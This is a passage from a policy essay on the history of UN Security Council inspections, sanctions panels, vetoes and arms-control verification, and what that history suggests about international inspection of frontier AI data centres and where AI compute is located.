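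Iraq in 1999 was therefore defeated but no longer isolated. Three permanent members had doubts about the inspectorate, and any of them could have vetoed the resolution. They used that power to get easier terms for Iraq and then let the resolution pass.

Inspectors did not return to Iraq until November 2002, almost three years after the resolution, when the United States had threatened to invade and the Council had unanimously given Iraq a final chance to comply. By mid-March 2003 UNMOVIC had carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites. It found no evidence that Iraq had continued or resumed its banned weapons programmes, as the United Nations' *Security Council Terminates Weapons Inspectors' Mandate in Iraq by Vote of 14-0-1* (2007) records. The inspectors left days before the invasion began.

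UNMOVIC then existed for four more years but could not inspect anything in Iraq. Its mandate had no end date, so the Council had to pass a new resolution to close it, which it did on 29 June 2007 at the request of Iraq's new government. Russia abstained because UNMOVIC had never officially certified that Iraq was disarmed. UNMOVIC's acting head, Demetrius Perricos, told the Council that it would have to accept a "residue of uncertainty".

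### Syria

On 21 August 2013 a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, a rebel-held area outside Damascus. The United States blamed the Syrian government and prepared to bomb it. Russia proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons instead, and Syria agreed to join the Chemical Weapons Convention.

On 27 September 2013 the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 2118, which ordered Syria to give inspectors immediate and unrestricted access to any site. A joint mission of the UN and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) began work in October. It oversaw the removal or destruction of about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals and closed on 30 September 2014. The OPCW could never confirm that Syria had declared everything.

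Syria had not lost a war when the Council adopted Resolution 2118, and Russia and China had already vetoed three drafts on Syria between October 2011 and July 2012. Security Council Report counts 18 drafts on Syria that have failed because of a veto since 2011. Russia vetoed all 18, and China joined it on ten. Resolution 2118 gave inspectors the right to enter an undefeated state that a permanent member was prepared to defend, so the historical claim is false.

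The argument about AI depends on a state being isolated in the sense that no permanent member would use its veto for it. Syria was not isolated in that sense, because Russia had used its veto for it three times. It was isolated in other ways, since the Arab League had suspended it and the United States and the European Union had imposed sanctions on it.

Russia's vote for the inspections probably did more for the Syrian government than another veto would have. A veto could not have stopped American strikes, whereas inspection removed the immediate reason for them and left President Bashar al-Assad in power. A permanent member may accept inspectors in a friendly country if it expects something worse to happen without them.

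The second Syrian body is harder to explain this way, because no American attack was imminent in 2015. Reports of chemical attacks continued after the joint mission closed. The OPCW could investigate whether chemical weapons had been used, but it then had no mandate to identify who had used them. On 7 August 2015 the Council unanimously created the Joint Investigative Mechanism to do that. France's ambassador later recalled, in the UN Security Council's *The situation in the Middle East* (2017), that Russia and the United States had proposed the mechanism together. Russia may have expected the investigators to blame armed groups more often than the government, or to be unable to decide.

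The mechanism eventually held the Syrian government responsible for four attacks and non-state actors for two, according to a table by SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. Three of the government attacks, in 2014 and 2015, involved chlorine. The fourth was a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun on 4 April 2017. Both attacks by non-state actors involved sulphur mustard.

### Yemen

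Yemen's government lost its capital, Sanaa, to the Houthi movement in 2014. In April 2015 the Council banned arms supplies to the Houthis and their allies. The Saudi-led coalition fighting them stopped and searched ships, which delayed food and fuel, most of which Yemen imports. Yemen's internationally recognised government asked the UN for a faster system that shippers would trust.

The UN Verification and Inspection Mechanism started work in May 2016 in Djibouti, across the Red Sea from Yemen. Shipping companies send it their cargo documents before sailing to ports outside the Yemeni government's control. Staff review the documents, inspect some ships and clear those that comply with the embargo.

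Yemen is a second exception to the claim, because its government was a willing party. It is a weaker exception than Syria, because the checks apply to traffic bound for territory that the government does not control. The claim could be made to fit by treating the Houthis as the real target, since they were under a Council embargo and had no ally willing to veto it, but it would then no longer be about states.

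### Would anybody have vetoed it?

"Defeated or isolated" describes Iraq in 1991 but fits the later cases poorly. A simpler rule is that the Council inspects a state when no permanent member is willing to use its veto to protect it at the time. This rule covers all six bodies and allows for members changing their positions, as Russia did when it voted for inspections in Syria in 2013 and 2015 and vetoed them in 2017.

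This rule necessarily fits the record, because the Council can create an inspectorate only if no permanent member vetoes it. The rule restates how the Council votes and cannot predict which states the Council will inspect next.

A more useful version says why a permanent member holds back. In each case, the states with a veto seem to have preferred inspection to what they expected without it:

- In 1991 the inspections were part of a ceasefire that all five permanent members wanted.
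- In 1999 France and Russia got a softer text and a possible way out of sanctions for Iraq.
- In 2013 Russia avoided American strikes on its ally.
- In 2016 inspections sped up trade with Yemen, and its government wanted them.

The Joint Investigative Mechanism of 2015 is the hard case to explain, because Russia gave up a lot for no obvious return. This version could at least be disproved if a permanent member let inspectors into a close ally when it had nothing to gain or fear.

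Even a protected state can therefore face Council inspection, for as long as its protector tolerates it. If a close partner of China were training dangerous AI models, China might accept inspectors there to prevent a military strike or to keep the models out of other hands. If the inspectors' mandate had an end date, China could also end the inspections by vetoing its renewal once they became embarrassing.

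Three countries are too few to establish much more than this. The six bodies are not independent tests, because the three Iraqi ones stem from the same war and had many of the same staff, and the second Syrian one grew out of the first. A rule about inspected states that held only half the time would still hold in all three countries one time in eight by chance.

The record is even less informative about the permanent members, which are five of the UN's 193 members. If the Council had picked three countries at random to inspect, it would have missed all five about 92% of the time. The absence of any Council inspection in the United States or China is therefore no evidence that one is impossible, and the evidence for that comes from the voting rule instead.

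The cases are also a biased sample, because they include only inspections that the Council approved. The list omits inspections that hidden vetoes prevented, so readers cannot tell from it how many other states a permanent member protected.

### Panels of experts

The Council has created panels of experts more readily than inspectorates, probably because panels threaten governments less. A panel's power comes from publishing its findings under the UN's name.

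The Council created the panel on North Korea in June 2009 with Resolution 1874, which passed 15–0. China, North Korea's treaty ally, voted for it and for every other major sanctions resolution against the country from 2006 to 2017. In 2010 the Council created the panel on Iran with Resolution 1929, which passed 12–2, with Brazil and Turkey against and Lebanon abstaining. All five permanent members supported both panels.

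The panels monitored North Korea and Iran without either country's agreement. Both countries were isolated, but neither had been defeated. The panels are evidence only that permanent members will let the UN collect and publish information about their friends, so they are not better evidence of the Council's reach than the inspectorates are. No Council-created inspectorate has entered North Korea, even in the years when all five permanent members were voting for sanctions.

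Russia has since opposed several panels. In August 2023 it vetoed a resolution to renew the sanctions on Mali and their panel, which 13 members supported and China abstained on. Mali's military government, which had brought in Russian mercenaries, had asked for the sanctions to end. Jennifer Locetta, the American deputy ambassador, complained in 2026 that members had also delayed or refused appointments to the panels on Yemen and the Central African Republic, according to the Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts* (2026).

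### Russia closes the Syria mechanism

The Joint Investigative Mechanism had a one-year mandate, so the Council had to keep renewing it. The 2016 renewal came late, and many experienced staff left while waiting to learn whether they would keep their jobs. Uruguay's ambassador said it had taken six months to get the mechanism working again.

Russia cast three vetoes against the next renewal:

| Date in 2017 | Draft | Vote | Who opposed or abstained |
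|---|---|---|---|
| 24 October | One more year | 11–2–2 | Russia and Bolivia against; China and Kazakhstan abstained |
| 16 November | One more year, from the United States | 11–2–2 | Russia and Bolivia against; China and Egypt abstained |
| 17 November | A short extension, from Japan | 12–2–1 | Russia and Bolivia against; China abstained |

The mandate expired at midnight after the third vote.

At the October meeting, Russia's ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, wanted the Council to read the report on Khan Shaykhun, due in two days, before deciding whether the investigators should continue. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Renew Mandate of Joint Investigative Mechanism*, he said Russia would accept clear and incontrovertible proof of guilt. He proposed a delay until 7 November, but the Council voted it down.

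The report arrived on 26 October and held the Syrian government responsible for the attack, which killed almost 100 people (Arms Control Association, *Panel Cites Syrian Regime in Sarin Attack*). Syria said that the investigators were following American and Western instructions (SANA, Syria's state news agency, *Syria rejects report of OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism*, 2017). The mechanism's head, Edmond Mulet, told the Council that the evidence was credible and sufficient (UN News, *Both ISIL and Syrian Government responsible for use of chemical weapons*, 2017).

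By 17 November Russia was attacking the investigation itself. Nebenzia called the mechanism's work on Khan Shaykhun "fictitious" and said it had spent two years approving unproven accusations against Syria. Russia would not agree to an extension until the Council fixed these faults. He also blamed the Western members for the closure, because they had voted against a rival text from Russia, China and Bolivia the day before. UN News' *Security Council again fails to extend panel investigating use of chemical weapons* reports that this text got four votes in favour, seven against and four abstentions. It would have failed even if the Western members had no veto.

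The American ambassador, Nikki Haley, said Russia would never accept a mechanism that exposed its ally. She pointed out that Japan's draft called for proposals to improve the investigators' methods, in almost the same words as Russia's text. Nebenzia replied that the Secretary-General could not write proposals reflecting the views of Council members who flatly disagreed.

Some governments that wanted to keep the mechanism agreed with part of Russia's criticism of its methods. Egypt voted for Japan's draft but said investigators needed to visit attack sites and collect their own samples promptly. Ethiopia had said in October that the Council could not overlook Russian and Bolivian concerns. But if method had been Russia's main concern, it could easily have accepted Japan's draft and pressed for changes while the mechanism continued. Its refusal to do so makes the critics' explanation more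 convincing.

Russia voted to renew the mechanism's mandate in November 2016, even though the investigators had already held the Syrian government responsible for three chlorine attacks. Findings against Syria therefore may not fully explain why Russia later closed the mechanism. The sarin attack at Khan Shaykhun was a more serious case. The United States had bombed a Syrian airbase in response, and Russia had denounced the strike as aggression, so a finding against Syria would also support the American justification for it.

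An AI inspectorate might follow a similar course. A government could accept reports of late paperwork or a small excess of computing power for a year or two, then end the mandate when inspectors found something serious.

### Russia closes the North Korea panel

On 28 March 2024 Russia vetoed a one-year extension of the panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea. Thirteen members voted in favour and China abstained. The panel stopped work at the end of April, but the sanctions stayed in force because they have no end date.

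Nebenzia argued that the sanctions no longer suited the situation on the Korean peninsula and had failed to make the region safer. He accused the panel of repeating biased Western information and of relying on newspaper stories and poor photographs. Russia had asked for the sanctions themselves to come up for renewal every year, which would have let any permanent member end them with a veto, but other members refused.

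Critics said Russia was buying North Korean weapons for its war in Ukraine and cast the veto because the panel was investigating the trade. South Korea's ambassador compared the veto to destroying a security camera to avoid being caught in the act. According to *Russia and China Block Panel of Experts on Iran* (Kenyon, 2026), a blog post strongly critical of both governments, the panel's last report ran to about 600 pages and confirmed several Russian breaches of the sanctions. The report also noted that Russia had stopped publishing its official trade data in April 2022.

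In its final weeks the panel sent three experts to Ukraine, at the Ukrainian government's invitation, to examine the wreckage of a missile that had hit Kharkiv in January. They concluded that it was North Korean. Russia's objections to the sanctions may have been sincere, since it had argued for easing them before it invaded Ukraine. But by 2024 the panel was collecting evidence against Russia, a permanent member of the Council, which had not been the case when Russia voted to create the panel.

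This makes the North Korean case a closer parallel to AI inspection than the Syrian one. Russia was protecting an ally in Syria, but in the North Korean case it was also protecting itself from a body that the Council had set up to monitor another state. An AI panel assigned to a small country could face a veto for the same reason if it traced that country's chips to an American supplier or its models to a Chinese laboratory.

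### Russia and China close the Iran panel

The Iran panel stopped work in January 2016, when the nuclear deal took effect. It was formally restored in September 2025 but did not resume work, because the Council never approved the members that Guterres proposed. On 17 September 2026 the United States asked for a one-year extension of the panel's mandate, which was due to expire on 26 September. Eleven members voted in favour, Russia and China voted against, and Pakistan and Somalia abstained.

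Russia and China, which deny that the sanctions returned, said there was no panel to renew. Russia also objected to holding the meeting because it considered the Iranian nuclear question closed and no longer on the Council's agenda, according to Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026). Nebenzia said both countries had urged Washington not to force a vote, and that it had chosen confrontation.

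China's ambassador, Fu Cong, also argued that talks on the nuclear programme were deadlocked and that a disputed resolution would divide the Council and make diplomacy harder, according to *China, Russia veto Iran sanctions panel extension at UN* (2026) in the state-owned China Daily. His argument had some force, because the draft's sponsor was at war with Iran. American and Israeli forces had struck Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and a new war that began in February 2026 had reached a stalemate by the time of the vote.

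Western states said that Russia and China had acted out of self-interest. Locetta said that the two countries wanted to suppress reporting on their own dealings with Iran, and that the Council was losing its main source of impartial evidence on sanctions breaches. The United Kingdom accused both of shielding Iran. France said that the return of the sanctions had legally revived the panel and obliged the Council to consider renewing it. Iran's mission thanked Russia and China for the veto.

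The loss of the panel mattered more because other inspectors were also shut out. The IAEA had been unable to check Iran's enriched uranium since the strikes of June 2025. The agency last estimated that the stockpile included 440.9 kilograms enriched to as much as 60%, a short technical step from weapons grade.

The revived panel had published nothing, so Russia and China could not have been punishing it for its findings. They may have feared what it would report, as Locetta said. But their legal position alone would have required a no vote, because voting to extend the panel would have meant admitting that the sanctions were back. This veto is weaker evidence of a cover-up than the veto on North Korea.

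### Monitoring outside the Council

Governments that lose a vote in the Council can sometimes move the work elsewhere. In June 2018 the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention voted 82 to 24 to let the OPCW identify who had carried out chemical attacks in Syria. Russia voted against, but it has no veto in the OPCW. The new investigators later blamed the Syrian government for further attacks. They could take over because Syria already belonged to a treaty organisation for chemical weapons, and there is no equivalent organisation for AI.

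On 16 October 2024, eleven states announced the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, which replaced the North Korea panel and was set up without a treaty. Its members are Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They still regard the UN sanctions as binding, and they collect and publish evidence of breaches themselves.

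The team's first report, in May 2025, covered military cooperation between North Korea and Russia. It said that North Korea had sent Russia at least 100 ballistic missiles and up to nine million rounds of artillery and rocket ammunition in 2024, as well as more than 11,000 soldiers. A second report, in October 2025, covered North Korean hacking and North Koreans who take remote technology jobs under false identities. It estimated that North Korea had stolen at least $2.8 billion in cryptocurrency between January 2024 and September 2025.

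The team has some advantages over the panel. Its members can pool their own intelligence, no Russian or Chinese expert can hold up a report, and Russia cannot end the team with a vote. But the team has less legitimacy, so governments that distrust Washington can dismiss its findings more easily than they could dismiss the panel's. The panel's eight experts included one Russian and one Chinese, and its reports were UN documents. The team consists of the United States and ten of its allies, and North Korea's foreign minister called it unlawful.

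It also has no more access to North Korea than the panel had. Satellites, shipping records, intercepted messages and captured weapons can reveal a lot about missiles and ammunition, because these have to be transported. They would reveal less about an AI model, although they might help locate large data centres and smuggled chips.

After the Iran veto, France said it would study other ways to enforce the sanctions, and the Associated Press mentioned a similar team as one possibility. Countries could also form such a team for AI without asking the Council. If the United States led it, other members would have good information about Chinese chip imports but much less reason to expect an honest report on American laboratories.

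## What inspection permanent members have refused and accepted

Permanent members have sometimes admitted inspectors voluntarily. All five have opened some of their nuclear plants to the IAEA, and Washington and Moscow inspected each other's missiles for about three decades. Members have also refused inspection, first after a 1946 plan proposed inspectors with authority over the great powers.

### The Baruch Plan

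In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. On 14 June its representative on the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, the financier Bernard Baruch, offered to give them up once an international system of control was working. *The Baruch Plan* (1946), the text of his speech, describes an International Atomic Development Authority with far more power than today's IAEA. It would survey the world's uranium and thorium, manage every plant that could make dangerous amounts of nuclear fuel, and license and inspect safer activities such as running research reactors. Only the Authority would be allowed to research atomic explosives.

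This monopoly would have simplified inspection, because inspectors who found anyone else running a dangerous plant would not have had to work out what it was for. Baruch also wanted the Authority to lead the world in atomic research, because inspectors who knew less than the people running the plants might miss a violation. AI inspectors would have the same difficulty, since AI companies employ many of the leading experts and keep their best methods secret.

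Much of the plan came from a report that a State Department committee had finished in March. According to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), the committee assumed that inspection alone would not be enough, so it proposed international ownership. Baruch gave private industry a larger role and added a clause on the veto.

Baruch told the commission that "there must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". He argued mainly that there would be little time for debate, because once many countries had nuclear plants, a government that seized one might build a bomb within 12 months. The treaty would therefore list the violations and set the penalties in advance. The exception to the veto would apply only to atomic energy.

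Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, presented a very different plan:

| | American plan | Soviet plan |
|---|---|---|
| Existing bombs | The United States disposes of them once controls are working | Their owners destroy them within three months of the treaty taking effect |
| Materials and research | An international authority controls the dangerous parts | No international control |
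| Checking compliance | The authority's own inspectors | A committee under the Security Council |
| Penalties | Fixed in the treaty | Set by each country's own laws |
| Veto | None over punishment | Applies to all atomic matters |

Soviet diplomats later moved towards the American position on inspection. Documents described in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* show that a scientific adviser warned in October that the Soviet Union appeared to oppose verification altogether. On 7 November the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, proposed permanent international control with special inspection bodies inside the Security Council system, and Stalin approved the idea two days later.

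By December, Gromyko accepted that inspectors should follow their own rules and make some decisions by majority, according to Kihss's report for the New York Herald Tribune (1946, reprinted as *1946*). On paper, the Soviet Union would have let inspectors do their daily work without a veto, but it would not give up its veto over sanctions.

The Atomic Energy Commission approved a report based on Baruch's plan on 30 December 1946. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the ten other members, including the other four permanent members of the Security Council, voted for it. The text, which the National Library of New Zealand reproduces, barred governments from using a veto to "obstruct the course of control or inspection".

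*Australian Delegation, United Nations, to Department of External Affairs* (1946), a cable sent the same day, lists Gromyko's three main objections. He argued that the report did not place the control system within the Security Council, that its proposals on the veto amounted to a revision of the Charter, and that a decision to ban atomic weapons should have come first.

The commission could only make recommendations. Its report went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, and by early 1947 the plan had no realistic chance of adoption, according to a history from OSTI, the US Energy Department's information office. In June 1948 the Soviet Union vetoed a resolution approving the commission's work. That November the General Assembly endorsed the majority's plan by 40 votes to 6, according to a document in the Marshall Islands archive of ICAAD, a human rights group. The Assembly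 could not impose the plan, and the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949.

The veto probably did not cause the plan to fail, though it got most of the attention. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, argued at the time that the veto would matter little once a country had broken the treaty, because the others could respond however they liked, including by declaring war. Zaidi and Dafoe agree and call the veto strategically irrelevant. This argument is persuasive for a violation by the United States or the Soviet Union, but the veto could still have mattered if the violator had been a smaller country that the Soviet Union wanted to protect.

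The order of the steps was a harder problem. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would reveal its uranium supplies near the start, while the United States kept its bombs until later and could still abandon the process. Wallace complained that Moscow would have to give up its only two bargaining advantages, secrecy about the state of its atomic research and the size of its uranium reserves, before Washington decided whether to continue. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have had to disarm before it could trust the inspections.

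Neither government wanted an agreement badly enough to solve this. Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said decades later that Stalin would never have given it up. Many American officials expected to keep their monopoly for years. Zaidi and Dafoe also doubt that any inspection system could have satisfied both sides, because a system that required enough openness to reassure Washington would have looked to Moscow like a threat to its survival.

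### The Pacific trust territory

In 1947 the United States accepted Security Council oversight of the Marshall Islands and other Pacific islands that Japan had ruled before the war. The United States governed them under a UN "trusteeship", an arrangement used for several former colonies in which one country governed and the UN supervised. The General Assembly normally supervised trusteeships, but the United States had these islands classed as a "strategic area". Article 83 of the Charter made the Security Council responsible for supervising strategic areas, so the United States could veto decisions about its own supervision.

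The Council approved the terms on 2 April 1947, and they took effect on 18 July, according to the UN Security Council's *Trusteeship Agreement for the Former Japanese Mandated Islands* (1947). The United States said it would not veto two amendments it disliked, because it was a party to the agreement as well as a member of the Council. One of them would have let the Council change or end the agreement without American consent. The American representative added that his government could still withdraw the whole draft if the amendments passed, according to the United Nations' *Article 83*. This gave the United States the protection of a veto without casting one, and both amendments failed.

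Article 13 of the agreement allowed UN visits, annual reports and petitions from the islanders. But the United States could limit all three in any area it declared "closed for security reasons", a phrase used in a later UN Security Council debate.

The United States closed Eniwetok, an atoll in the Marshall Islands, from 1 December 1947 to prepare for nuclear tests, and moved about 145 residents to another atoll. In a telegram, the U.S. State Department (1947) told the American delegation that the closure was a "unilateral act" and did not depend on the Council. The United States carried out three nuclear tests there in April and May 1948, according to a chronology in the ICAAD archive. It closed Bikini, another atoll, on 2 April 1953 to carry out "necessary atomic experiments", as it told the Council in the *Letter dated 2 April 1953 from the Representative of the United States* (UN Security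 Council, 1953). The Council considered neither closure, according to the UN record of practice.

The closures suspended only the visits, so the UN could still read American reports and receive petitions. In March 1954 the largest American nuclear test, at Bikini, spread fallout over inhabited islands. Marshall Islanders petitioned the UN to stop the tests, which continued until 1958.

An agreement on AI could easily include a similar clause. Inspectors might visit ordinary commercial data centres while the host government barred them from the one that trained its military models. The trust territory better illustrates the risk of such clauses than American willingness to accept oversight, because the United States wrote the terms and the islands were thousands of miles from its mainland.

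### Visits by invitation

The Security Council has also sent delegations to permanent members' home territory. Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004 to keep weapons of mass destruction away from non-state actors, created a committee of all Council members. In April 2011 the Council encouraged the committee to visit states that invited it. The United States was the first country it visited, according to a U.S. government report (2013).

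The visit took place in and around Washington from 12 to 16 September 2011. According to the 1540 Committee's *Information Note* (2011), every member of the multinational delegation got clearance to enter several closely controlled sites, including a nuclear research reactor and biological laboratories. They talked freely with staff and saw a mock laboratory used for safety training, as well as security measures from the outer fences to the treatment of dangerous laboratory waste. The Arms Control Association adds that the hosts included the Defense Department.

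The committee stressed that this was not an inspection. The two sides had agreed on the programme beforehand, in consultations that included a preparatory visit in July, and they planned to write a joint report. The delegation was there to learn how the United States carried out the resolution, so it had no mandate to look for hidden weapons or check whether its hosts were telling the truth.

China and the United Kingdom then hosted the 1540 Committee in October and November 2014. The committee told the UN Security Council that both visits had improved its understanding of how the two countries worked. The British visit lasted one day, 7 November. According to the committee's *Information Note*, the delegation spent most of the day in meetings at the Foreign Office but also toured a Biosafety Level 4 laboratory, the type that handles the most dangerous germs, to see how it protected its staff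 and secured its germs. A similar tour of an AI company might cover its protection against theft without examining what its models can do.

The committee's experts cannot start such a visit themselves. They have no agreed mandate to approach a state unprompted, according to the Stimson Center's *The Implementation of UN Security Council Resolution 1540*.

The Council's counter-terrorism staff have a little more freedom to initiate visits. A committee of the Council draws up a yearly list of countries to visit, and its staff ask each government for consent, according to a United Nations guide. The delegation holds meetings, travels to relevant sites and presents its main findings to the host before leaving, then sends the committee a first assessment within two weeks. By September 2024 the staff had made 205 visits to 119 countries, all with the host's approval, according to the United Nations.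 The full findings may take much longer to become public. Hungary published the report on its June 2025 visit in July 2026, according to the United Nations (2026).

Permanent members have let Council delegations into their countries, including into sites that handle dangerous materials. If the Council agreed to create a committee on AI, the committee could probably arrange similar tours of American and Chinese laboratories, but the hosts would choose what to show it.

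### Nuclear plants

Inspectors with real powers have entered permanent members' territory under treaties and agreements. The NPT does not oblige the five permanent members to accept IAEA inspectors, but all five accepted some under "voluntary offer agreements" that took effect in the United Kingdom in 1978, the United States in 1980, France in 1981, the Soviet Union in 1985 and China in 1989.

Under these agreements, a government lists the civilian plants it is willing to open, and the IAEA chooses which of them to inspect. The United States has listed more than 200 sites, leaving out those directly important to national security. The IAEA has inspected only a handful of the listed sites, because it would rather spend its limited budget in countries that have promised not to build bombs. It has inspected a Russian-supplied uranium enrichment plant in China's Shaanxi province.

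Inspectors can learn little about the five countries' weapons from these inspections, whose purpose was largely political. In the 1960s, West Germany, Japan and other countries without nuclear weapons complained that inspections would put their nuclear industries at a disadvantage because American competitors would face none. President Lyndon Johnson responded in 1967 by offering to open American civilian plants to inspection too.

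The same bargain could be useful for AI. If Washington and Beijing wanted inspectors in smaller countries' data centres, those countries would probably ask why American and Chinese companies were exempt. Opening some commercial data centres to inspectors would partly answer that objection, but it would leave the most advanced work unchecked if the two governments could decide which sites to list.

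### Chemical plants and weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, applies the same rules to permanent members as to other members. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) watched Russia destroy about 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons by 2017 and the United States destroy nearly 28,000 tonnes by 2023. China declared no stockpile of its own, but it admits inspectors to its chemical industry and to sites where Japan abandoned chemical weapons during the Second World War. Before the pandemic, the OPCW carried out about 240 industry inspections a year worldwide, many of them at private companies.

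The convention also has a stronger tool, the challenge inspection. Any member can request an inspection of any site in another member's territory. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's Executive Council (31 of 41 members) vote to stop it within 12 hours, so no country can block one alone. All five permanent members accepted this rule, which resembles the reverse veto in the Iran deal. But nobody requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so the rule has never been tested against an unwilling great power.

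The United States also passed a law, the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998, that lets the president refuse any inspection that may threaten national security. The convention contains no such exception, so a refusal could put the United States in breach of it. When the Senate approved the convention in 1997, it had already required that chemical samples collected in the United States stay in the country for analysis. Other governments could use both limits as precedents for their own restrictions.

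The convention lets the host protect secrets during a challenge inspection. Staff may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers, as long as they make a reasonable effort to show by other means that the site complies. A country can also reject individual inspectors in advance.

### Missile bases

American and Soviet inspectors went much further by checking weapons that both countries still relied on. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 abolished a class of ground-launched missiles. For 13 years, each country stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories, at Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah. START I, signed in 1991, extended inspections to long-range missiles. According to Wasil and colleagues, inspectors stayed at certain factories around the clock and could check any vehicle large enough to carry a missile covered by the treaty.

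New START, which took effect in February 2011, dropped the permanent presence but allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. The United States and Russia carried out 328 in all. At a missile base, the host told the inspectors how many warheads each missile there carried, and the inspectors chose one missile to check. The host could cover the warheads before showing them, which let the inspectors count them without learning how they worked.

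Inspections under New START, the nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. After Russia refused in August 2022 to restart them, the United States formally accused it of breaking the treaty. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation, blaming Western support for Ukraine, and in June the United States revoked Russian inspectors' visas. Both countries said they would keep to the treaty's limits on weapons, but neither could check the other's compliance on site. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

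China took no part in these treaties and has never let American inspectors count its missiles. An AI agreement would need both China and the United States, but the long record of reciprocal inspection is between Washington and Moscow.

### Could AI inspection work on the same terms?

The permanent members agreed to these inspections before anyone had accused them of a particular violation, and they negotiated limits on what inspectors could see. They usually got something in return. The missile treaties gave each side equal access to the other's bases, and the voluntary offers helped persuade other countries to accept much stricter inspections.

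Data centres could fit this pattern fairly well. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) argues that, with enough preparation, the main obstacles to checking rules on AI training that uses very large numbers of specialised chips would be no worse than those that states overcame in nuclear arms control. For example, governments might not want to reveal where their data centres are, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were. He roughly estimates that the direct costs of inspection would be no higher than those states already accept for nuclear inspections.

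Much of this depends on finding an equivalent of the covers on the warheads, a way for inspectors to confirm what the chips had been doing without reading the model or the customers' data. One approach is to build a mechanism into the chips that records enough about a training run to show whether it broke the rules. Baker thought this might be feasible, but said making it secure and affordable needed more research. Without such a mechanism, the host would probably insist on something like the chemical inspectors' rules. If the staff logged off the computers in a data centre, inspectors could learn little beyond the number of chips.

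AI laboratories would be much harder to open to inspectors. Their main secrets are code, experimental results and what the researchers know, and an inspector could learn some of these without taking anything physical. The closest nuclear equivalent is a laboratory that designs warheads, and the missile treaties gave inspectors no right to enter those. In 2001 the United States rejected a plan to verify the Biological Weapons Convention, and Wasil and colleagues cite its concern for proprietary information as a reason. AI companies would have the same concern, and their government might share it.

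American law could accommodate inspectors at private companies. Under the 1998 chemical weapons law, officials can seek a warrant if a company refuses to admit them, which respects the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches. Congress could pass a similar law for data centres, but it could also copy the provision that lets the president refuse inspections.

Reciprocity might be the hardest condition to meet. The United States and China both have large data centres, so they could agree to an equal number of visits, but whichever country was ahead would have more secrets to lose. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that extra nuclear weapons add little once a country is sure it could retaliate after an attack, while AI has no obvious point at which further progress stops being useful. A government that thinks a small technical lead could be decisive will be reluctant to risk losing it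 by letting its main rival visit. Inspectors from neutral countries might reduce this fear, though both governments would still worry about spies among them.

Baker recommends starting with a limited system that governments can expand later. The strongest nuclear inspections all grew out of weaker ones, and Washington and Moscow inspected intermediate-range missiles before the more important long-range ones. An early AI agreement might cover a few declared data centres and count only their chips.

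Such a system would have a serious weakness because it could miss undeclared data centres. Early IAEA inspections concentrated on the sites governments declared and repeatedly missed secret ones. Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon while under inspection, which led governments to strengthen the rules. To find undeclared data centres, AI inspectors would need satellite images, records of chip sales and tips from intelligence agencies, and they would need the right to enter the sites they found.

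## How much frontier AI lies in states with a veto

The case against relying on the Security Council depends on the United States and China having most of the world's frontier AI. We can check this by looking at where AI chips are, who owns them and which countries produce the leading models.

Of these measures, location determines which state would have to admit the inspectors, and ownership suggests which other government might object. Model counts come closest to measuring the danger, because a country can have many chips and use them mainly to target advertising.

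### AI compute by location

Researchers often count AI chips in "H100-equivalents", named after a common AI chip from the American company Nvidia. A newer chip that can do 2.3 times as many operations per second as the H100 counts as 2.3 H100-equivalents, as *AI Chip Owners*, by the research group Epoch AI, explains. Epoch estimates that companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025.

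An older estimate gave the United States about 75% of the world's AI compute and China 15%. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) based it on public information about some 500 large systems up to March 2025, and Epoch AI published the same shares for May 2025. The dataset covered only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, but Pilz and colleagues thought the split between countries was still broadly representative. The Chinese figure is the least certain. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats such data on China as a lower bound, because they cover only verified systems and China reveals little about its computing infrastructure.

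Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. Epoch last updated the underlying data on 12 November 2026. It now uses customs records and domestic production figures instead of a list of known data centres, so China's lower share does not necessarily mean that it has fallen behind since 2025.

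The new figures put about 18% of AI compute outside the United States and China. That share of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 would be 3.6 million, about twice what OpenAI was using at the time. Many countries and companies share those chips, so any single developer there would have far fewer.

Smuggling makes the Chinese figure less reliable. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch says this gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. It estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

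We also can't tell from a chip's location who uses it, or for what. A company in one country can rent computing power in another over the internet. Much of the world's AI compute is used for things other than frontier AI, such as recommending videos. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five developers with the most compute, all American (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta), together used less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025.

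### AI compute by owner

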